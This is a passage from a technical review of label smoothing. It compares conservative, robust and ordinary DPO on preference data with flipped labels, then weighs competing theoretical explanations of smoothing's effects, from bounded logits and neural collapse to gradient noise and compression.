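At a flip rate of f = 0.1, the recorded choice gets a weight of 1.125 and the other response gets −0.125. This is label smoothing with ε = −0.25, the same backward correction that other researchers had applied to noisy image labels. Conservative DPO instead smooths the labels further, although the flips have already softened them on average. If 10 per cent of labels are reversed, a response that everyone truly prefers has an average target of 0.9 under ordinary DPO and 0.82 under conservative DPO (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

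### Does conservative DPO help?

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons with 40 per cent of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1. They then trained two models on real dialogue preferences at f = 0.1 and measured how much each method raised the model's win rate against the chosen responses in the dataset.

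| Test | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, average score | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2 Large, improvement (%) | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B, improvement (%) | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Conservative DPO performed worst in each comparison. The dialogue comparison somewhat favours robust DPO, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose f by testing several values with robust DPO and then used the same value for conservative DPO. On the film reviews, conservative DPO was steadier than ordinary DPO. Its score stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout training, while ordinary DPO's fell from 0.93 to 0.72 before recovering to 0.88.

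Smoothing did help when used to train a separate reward model on the same film-review comparisons. After PPO, the average score was 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 without, though the robust loss again did better, at 0.94. The effect may differ from that in DPO because smoothing shrinks the margins. With 40 per cent of labels reversed, the best margin for a clear preference is 0.41 under DPO and only 0.08 under conservative DPO. In DPO, the margin directly determines how far the language model moves from its frozen copy, whereas PPO can still push the model a long way when the reward's scale is compressed. If this is right, a lower β should recover some of the performance that conservative DPO loses.

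Conservative DPO also did worse than ordinary DPO in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which measured win rates against a larger model's responses on a planning task. With 10, 20 and 30 per cent of labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 83.0, 81.5 and 79.6 per cent of the time, and conservative DPO won 73.4, 71.7 and 70.6 per cent. This version of conservative DPO used a different soft label for each pair instead of one fixed rate, so the comparison is more a test of the form of the loss than of uniform smoothing.

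Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, tested three models on seven sets of prompts without adding label errors. Conservative DPO won less than half of its comparisons with ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 cases, and its average win rate was 46 per cent. Each result comes from a single run judged by a reward model.

There is a theoretical case for smoothing some preference labels. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, point out that a single recorded choice gives a noisy estimate of the ideal gradient. Smoothing reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards indifference. If people truly prefer one response with probability q, the squared error is lowest at

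f = 2q(1 − q)

The best f is zero when everyone agrees, 0.18 when nine in ten people do, and 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. In the nine-in-ten case, smoothing reduces the squared error from 0.090 to 0.058. These figures are for a single label. Averaging over many similar comparisons reduces the noise but not the bias that smoothing introduces, so the best f should fall as the amount of data grows.

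The formula also implies that one rate can't suit every comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism of both conservative and robust DPO, and lists several newer methods that treat each comparison separately. Cho and colleagues propose one that uses the model's own margin to judge each label. It strengthens the update if the label seems right, reverses it if the label seems reversed, and weakens it if the comparison seems close to a tie. The method won 61 per cent of its comparisons with ordinary DPO on the data without added errors. Because its judgements come from the model being trained, it can reinforce that model's early mistakes, so it begins with ordinary DPO and corrects labels only later.

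## Competing explanations of why it helps

The Inception team justified label smoothing with an intuition about overfitting, and later researchers have proposed several rival explanations. A good explanation has to account for other effects besides the half-point gain in ImageNet accuracy. Smoothing also raises BLEU scores and helps with mislabelled data, but it makes a classifier's errors harder to detect and its frozen features less useful for new tasks.

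### Bounded logits as a regulariser

The oldest explanation is that smoothing prevents overfitting by limiting the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. With one-hot labels, widening this gap always lowers the loss, even on examples the network has already memorised. Smoothing changes the loss so that it is lowest at a finite gap.

Several results agree with this explanation. If it is right, the gains should be largest where overfitting is worst, and smoothing added more than a point of BLEU to a translation network without dropout but almost nothing to one with it. Other limits on confidence should also work about as well as smoothing, and the confidence penalty did so in translation, as did a penalty on squared logits on ImageNet. In the MaxSup ablation, nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the part of the penalty that limits how far the correct logit exceeds the logits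 of lower-scoring classes.

Smaller logits alone don't explain the benefit. Raising the temperature after training also shrinks every logit, but it can't improve image accuracy, and in translation it recovered only part of smoothing's BLEU gain. The limit on logits must therefore act during training, by changing what the network learns.

A toy calculation suggests how smoothing could discourage memorisation of wrong labels. Suppose a ten-class network gives an easy image's correct class a logit lead of 10 under one-hot training and 4.51 under smoothing. To memorise one mislabelled image, training has to change weights that the easy image also uses. If the change lowers the easy image's correct logit by 3, its one-hot loss rises by only 0.008 nats, but its smoothed loss rises by 0.73, about 90 times as much. Under smoothing, the loss on easy images therefore more strongly discourages such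 changes to the shared weights.

This version explains the benefits of smoothing but not its drawbacks. If smoothing only reduced overfitting, the features should be at least as useful for new tasks and errors should be no harder to detect. Xia and colleagues' gradient argument does explain why errors become harder to detect, but it depends on which predictions smoothing pushes down hardest and doesn't follow from a general limit on the logits.

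### Robustness to a wrong model

Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, dispute that limiting the logits helps. A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights reproduces the true class probabilities, for example when a linear classifier has to separate classes with a curved boundary. They argue that smoothing helps by making the loss more robust to misspecification.

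Their argument starts from the fact that a smoothed network's best output for class k is a softened version of the true probability r(k). Anyone who wants r(k) itself has to reverse the softening:

r(k) = [p(k) − ε/K] / (1 − ε)

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, undoing the smoothing turns an output of 0.64 into 0.7. But it turns outputs of 0 and 1 into −0.011 and 1.1, which aren't probabilities. In this view, smoothing combines a different loss with an awkward way of turning logits into estimates.

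To separate the two, Yamasaki and Tanaka designed a modified method that smooths the prediction as well as the label:

loss = −Σ q′(k) ln[(1 − ε) p(k) + ε/K]

This loss is lowest, on average, when p(k) equals r(k), so the outputs need no correction. It also doesn't limit the logits, because the loss on an example with a single certain label is again lowest at p(y) = 1. The modified method is ordinary cross-entropy at ε = 0 and becomes equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot labels as ε approaches 1.

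Yamasaki and Tanaka prove a trade-off for a modified form of label smoothing in two-class problems. With more smoothing, the method needs more data to reach the same precision when the model can represent the true probabilities, but is more robust when the model can't. They suggest that this trade-off explains why smoothing works well in practice, where models are seldom exactly right.

The robustness may come from a bound on the loss. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the modified loss on one example lies between 0.50 and 4.56 nats, however confident a wrong prediction is. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few examples that the model can't fit may dominate training. Forward correction, a method for noisy labels that smooths only the prediction, has a bounded loss for the same reason, and it generally did best on random label errors once tuned.

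But the ordinary smoothed loss has no such upper limit, and the trade-off theorems cover the modified method. When Yamasaki and Tanaka compared the two methods on a neural network, ordinary smoothing gave worse probability estimates and classifications. They conclude that squeezing the logits is harmful and recommend the modified method.

That conclusion conflicts with the ImageNet comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, in which a direct penalty on squared logits raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The first result compares a logit limit with an alternative loss, while the ImageNet result compares one with plain cross-entropy, and the networks and data also differ. Training the same ImageNet network with one-hot labels, ordinary smoothing, the modified loss and the squared-logit penalty would show whether the limit itself helps. The theory also explains less about very large networks, which can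 represent almost any set of probabilities on their training data.

### Neural collapse

A third explanation concerns the arrangement of the features. Neural collapse is a pattern that develops when a classifier keeps training long after it has fitted its training data. It has three parts:

- The features of all images in a class converge on the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, move to the corners of a symmetric simplex.
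- The final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's average.

Guo, Ross and colleagues tracked each part with a number that reaches zero when the collapse is complete. For the first part, they compared the spread within classes to the spread between them:

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which exists even when Σ_B has no ordinary inverse. For the second part, NC2, they computed the average logits for each class, scaled them to a fixed overall size and measured their distance from a perfect simplex.

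The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, with ε = 0.05. With smoothing, the training and test errors fell faster and the test error ended lower. NC1 and NC2 also fell faster and ended lower, while the third measure was about the same with or without smoothing. At equal NC1, the smoothed network had the lower NC2, so its class averages were closer to a simplex.

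Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way smoothing treats the wrong classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.91. The one-hot loss is 0.094 nats no matter how the other nine classes divide the remaining 0.09. The smoothed loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.50 if they share it equally, but 0.54 if one of them gets 0.05 and the other eight get 0.005 each. Smoothing therefore pushes the logits of the wrong classes to be equal, as they are in a simplex.

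They also varied ε from 0 to nearly 1. Collapse was weakest at the two extremes, and the norms of the features and weights shrank steadily as ε grew. Test error was also worst at the extremes, but it was surprisingly stable for ε between 0.02 and 0.8.

### An exact solution, and what it leaves out

In their theory, Guo, Ross and colleagues treat the features of the training images as free variables that training can set to any values. Real features depend on the image and on weights that all images share. The simplification assumes that a large network can produce whatever features would minimise the loss.

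The model penalises the squared size of the final-layer weights with strength λ_W and that of the features with strength λ_H. For N training images in equally large classes, with at least as many features as classes, they derive the exact minimum. All images of a class have the same features, the classes form a perfect simplex, and the correct logit leads every other by

z(y) − z(k) = ln[1 + K(1 − s)/s], where s = ε + √(K N λ_W λ_H)

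(If s is 1 or more, all the logits are equal.) This is the usual formula for the optimal gap with smoothed labels, with s in place of ε. The penalties on the weights and features therefore change the gap exactly as extra smoothing would. On CIFAR-10, where K is 10 and N is 50,000, √(KN) is about 707, so raising √(λ_W λ_H) by 0.00007 has about the same effect on the gap as raising ε by 0.05.

One-hot training with slightly stronger penalties would thus reach the same minimum as label smoothing. The theorem gives no reason to expect smoothing to improve a network whose weight decay is already well tuned. This fits the open-set tests, where weight decay alone worked about as well as smoothing. Since the minimum has a perfect simplex under both losses, the different amounts of collapse in the experiments must come from how close each network got to its minimum.

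Guo and colleagues conjecture that a better simplex improves accuracy on new images, while too much convergence within classes harms it. But smoothing increases both, so their account could fit either a gain or a loss in accuracy. Evidence from ImageNet suggests that tighter classes aren't enough to improve accuracy. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.05 to 0.08, the classes separated further but accuracy stayed the same.

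Neural collapse explains the side effects better, because tight clusters lose detail that new tasks need and give some errors high confidence.

Results with noisy labels conflict with the neural collapse account. In a fully collapsed network, a mislabelled training image sits at the centre of the wrong class, so stronger collapse should make the network memorise more wrong labels. On noisy CIFAR-100, smoothing instead halved the share of mislabelled images for which the network predicted the wrong label. The theorem also does not cover translation, because translation models usually have far fewer features than vocabulary tokens.

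### Conditioning and curvature

The faster convergence might explain some of the benefit, if smoothing makes the loss easier to minimise. Near a minimum, the difficulty of minimising the loss depends on its curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

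Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the most curved direction, and these make slow progress along the flattest. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures the problem. Guo and colleagues show that, at the minimum of their simplified model, it is

K × p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the correct class. Smoothing lowers p(y), so it lowers the condition number.

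The improvement is small at ordinary smoothing rates. Ignoring weight decay, the condition number for ten classes falls from 10 to 9.1 at ε = 0.1. For CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.05, it falls from 100 to about 95. A reduction of 5 to 9 per cent can hardly explain a visible difference in training speed. The result also applies only near the minimum, excludes directions with no curvature, and covers the final-layer weights and the features one at a time, with the other held fixed.

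The absolute size of the curvature changes much more. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, prove that the largest eigenvalue approaches zero as a network's predictions approach one-hot labels, provided the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. With smoothed labels it stays positive. The reason is visible in the curvature with respect to the logits, whose eigenvalues sum to

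1 − Σ p(k)²

The sum is 0 for a one-hot prediction and 1 − 0.829 = 0.171 at the smoothed optimum for ten classes and ε = 0.1.

With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent moves more slowly where the loss is flatter. Persistent curvature may therefore explain the faster convergence better than the condition number does. It also supports the Inception team's idea that smoothed networks remain more adaptable. The proof assumes that the network's weights keep affecting the logits, but strictly they must keep affecting the differences between logits, because raising all logits equally doesn't change the loss.

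Liu and colleagues studied sudden jumps in the training loss of networks trained without weight decay for up to 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. With one-hot labels, the jumps occurred in every architecture they tested except ResNet-18. The team traced the jumps to rounding. Once the correct logit leads by more than about 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds its gradient to zero, while the wrong logits keep tiny gradients. The gradients no longer sum to zero, so the final-layer weights drift and the features grow. When the correct logit's gradient becomes nonzero again, the Adam optimiser, which enlarges its steps after a period of small gradients, takes a very large step and the loss jumps.

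Label smoothing prevented these jumps, since for ten classes the best lead is far below 16 at any usual smoothing rate, but it introduced another kind. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2, and a similar limit applies to Adam. One-hot training moves away from this limit as its curvature vanishes, while smoothed training can stay near it. Liu and colleagues show the new jumps in a training curve. The result counts against the view that smoothing simply makes optimisation easier, but it doesn't concern accuracy on new images.

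### Less noisy gradients

Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* that smoothing can reduce this noise. Let g be the gradient of the one-hot loss over all the data, and let σ² be the average squared distance between g and the gradient from a single labelled example. Let δσ² be the same average, still measured from g, when the uniform distribution replaces each example's label.

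The gradient for a smoothed label is a weighted average of the other two, so its average squared distance from g is at most

(1 − ε)σ² + εδσ²

The bound is lower than σ² only if δ is less than 1. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.95σ² for δ = 0.5 and 1.1σ² for δ = 2.

Xu and colleagues don't measure δ for the uniform distribution, but one can calculate it in a simple case. Take ten equally common classes and look only at the final layer's biases, whose gradient for each example is the predicted probability minus the target. If the network gives the correct class a probability of p on every image and divides the rest equally, g is zero and

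δ = [(p − 0.1) / (1 − p)]²

At the start of training, when p is 0.1, δ is zero. It rises to 1 at p = 0.55 and about 7,900 at p = 0.99, so in this example the uniform distribution meets the condition only early in training. The bound is pessimistic, since at ε = 0.1 the smoothed gradient stays closer to g than the one-hot gradient does until p exceeds 0.955.

Noisy labels keep δ low. If 36 per cent of the labels are wrong at random and a ten-class network has learned the label frequencies without memorising any errors, δ is 0.56. With a low δ, smoothing should reduce gradient noise for most of the run, which fits smoothing's larger gains on noisy data. The prediction is less favourable for translation, where a calibrated network that gets 80 per cent of its training tokens right has a δ of at least 1.8.

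The convergence theorem that Xu and colleagues build on this bound covers an unusual setting. It sets ε to 1/(1 + δ), so any δ below 1 requires a smoothing rate above 0.5, whereas their experiments used 0.1 and 0.4. Under the theorem, the number of training examples needed to shrink the gradient to a small size τ is proportional to 1/τ² instead of 1/τ⁴, but only if δ is no more than τ²/(4σ²). A δ that small puts nearly all the weight on the substitute label. That might suit the outputs of a very accurate teacher, but not a uniform distribution.

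Xu and colleagues also tested the practical advice that follows from the theory, which is to smooth the labels at first and then switch to one-hot labels. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-18 networks, averaged over five runs. In the last row, the predictions of a network pretrained on ImageNet replace the uniform distribution.

| Data | ε | One-hot (%) | Smoothed throughout (%) | Smoothed, then one-hot (%) |
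|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 0.4 | 82.31 | 82.80 | 83.93 |
| Birds, 200 species | 0.4 | 75.31 | 76.97 | 77.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 76.87 | 77.77 | 78.04 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained targets | 0.1 | 76.87 | 78.07 | 78.55 |

The last column reports the best of several switching times, chosen using the test data, so it somewhat overstates the gain. But on dogs, all seven switching times beat smoothing throughout training. This fits the calculation above, in which smoothing reduces noise mainly at the start. It is harder to reconcile with the bounded-logit explanation, because the logits can grow again after the switch. By the best switching times, though, the learning rate had already fallen at least tenfold, which left less opportunity to overfit.

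Xu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained targets did better because their δ is smaller. These targets may also have helped by conveying which classes are alike, which the uniform distribution can't do. Their advantage over uniform smoothing, 0.3 points without a switch, is about the size of the standard deviations.

Smoothing doesn't always help, even when overfitting is a known problem. In *Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied prompt tuning in CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by training a few vectors that stand in for words such as "a photo of a", while the rest of the network stays fixed. Chen and colleagues tuned these vectors on some ImageNet classes and found that uniform smoothing slightly lowered accuracy on other classes throughout tuning.

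Their remedy uses one-hot labels for several epochs, then soft labels for one, and repeats the cycle. If the cycle lasts m epochs, the noise term in their bound is

(1 − ε/m + εδ/m)σ²

They point out that the bound for alternation is smaller than the bound for constant smoothing when δ exceeds 1. But one-hot training then has an even smaller bound, σ². If δ is below 1, constant smoothing has the smallest bound of the three. Alternation therefore never has the smallest bound, so the theory can't explain why it beat both alternatives in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

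Noise in the gradient can also help. DisturbLabel has the same average gradient as label smoothing but more noise, and it improved a small network on which smoothing had almost no effect.

### Compression

The information bottleneck is a principle for learning representations. From an input X, a network should compute a representation T that says as much as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. In terms of mutual information, the goal is to

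maximise I(T; Y) while keeping I(X; T) ≤ r

for some limit r. Lower values of r force more compression. Bounds from learning theory limit the gap between training and test performance more tightly when I(X; T) is small, which is why compression might improve accuracy.

In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Sota Kudo takes T to be a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. For the central result, Kudo assumes that no input appears in the training data with two different labels and that the network is flexible enough to give any probabilities to any training input. Under these assumptions, label smoothing reaches the best possible trade-off on the training data, and raising ε from 0 to 1 moves along the whole useful range of compression.

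The result is correct, but it implies less than it may seem to. A network that fits its smoothed labels exactly gives every image of a class the same output, so T contains no information about the image beyond its label. For ten equally common classes, I(X; T) and I(T; Y) are then both 2.30 nats with one-hot labels and 1.80 nats at ε = 0.1. The one-hot solution has already removed everything irrelevant to the label, so smoothing discards only half a nat of information about the label itself. Other schemes, such as replacing the correct answer with a blank some of the time, reach the same trade-off. Kudo acknowledges these trivial solutions and cites smoothing's practical record as evidence that it isn't one of them.

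Measurements on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 102 kinds of flower agreed with the theorem for every ε from 0 to 0.9. The exception noted earlier, for inputs with conflicting labels, comes from Kudo's test on CIFAR-10H, which has many people's labels for each of 10,000 images. Uniform smoothing probably fell short there because it doesn't reflect which classes people confuse.

Two further experiments examined whether compression could remove irrelevant information from a network's internal features. In the first, a ResNet-56 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images partly covered by handwritten digits and to ignore the digits. A second classifier then predicted the digits from the ResNet's penultimate-layer features. It did much worse when the ResNet had been trained with smoothing, so smoothing had removed information about the digits. But accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes didn't clearly improve.

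The second experiment surrounded each handwritten digit with twelve fragments of the same digit. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction suggested that the network trained on one-hot labels used the fragments as well as the whole digit, while the one trained with smoothing mostly ignored them. The exception was the digit 1, which is hard to tell from a stray straight line. Accuracy was 97.99 per cent with one-hot labels and 98.05 per cent with smoothing.

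In both cases smoothing compressed the features without a clear gain in accuracy, which counts against compression as the reason for the gains. Compression more easily explains the losses, since details that distinguish images of the same class help with new tasks, and some also indicate how hard an image is. But this explanation is still incomplete, because the theorem covers only the output. As Kudo notes, a network could compress its output and still keep redundant information in earlier layers.

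The result also doesn't extend to networks that are far from an exact fit, such as a translation network that predicts only 80 per cent of its training tokens correctly. Mislabelled images satisfy the first assumption if each has a single label, but the optimum then gives the wrong label a probability of 0.91 (for ten classes and ε = 0.1), so the theorem doesn't explain why smoothed networks memorise fewer label errors.

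### The explanations against the measured cases

In the table, "predicts" means that the explanation gives a reason to expect the measured result. "Fails" means that it gives no such reason, or gives a reason to expect the opposite. "Open" means that the result might follow, but a step in the argument is missing or untested. The measured results are higher image accuracy, higher BLEU than temperature scaling achieves, worse detection of errors, worse transfer with frozen features, and higher accuracy after training on random label errors.

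| Explanation | Image accuracy | Translation | Error detection | Transfer | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded logits during training | predicts | predicts | fails | fails | predicts |
| Robustness to a wrong model | open | open | fails | fails | predicts |
| Neural collapse | open | open | predicts | predicts | fails |
| Conditioning and curvature | open | open | fails | fails | open |
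| Less noisy gradients | open | open | fails | fails | predicts |
| Compression | open | open | predicts | predicts | open |
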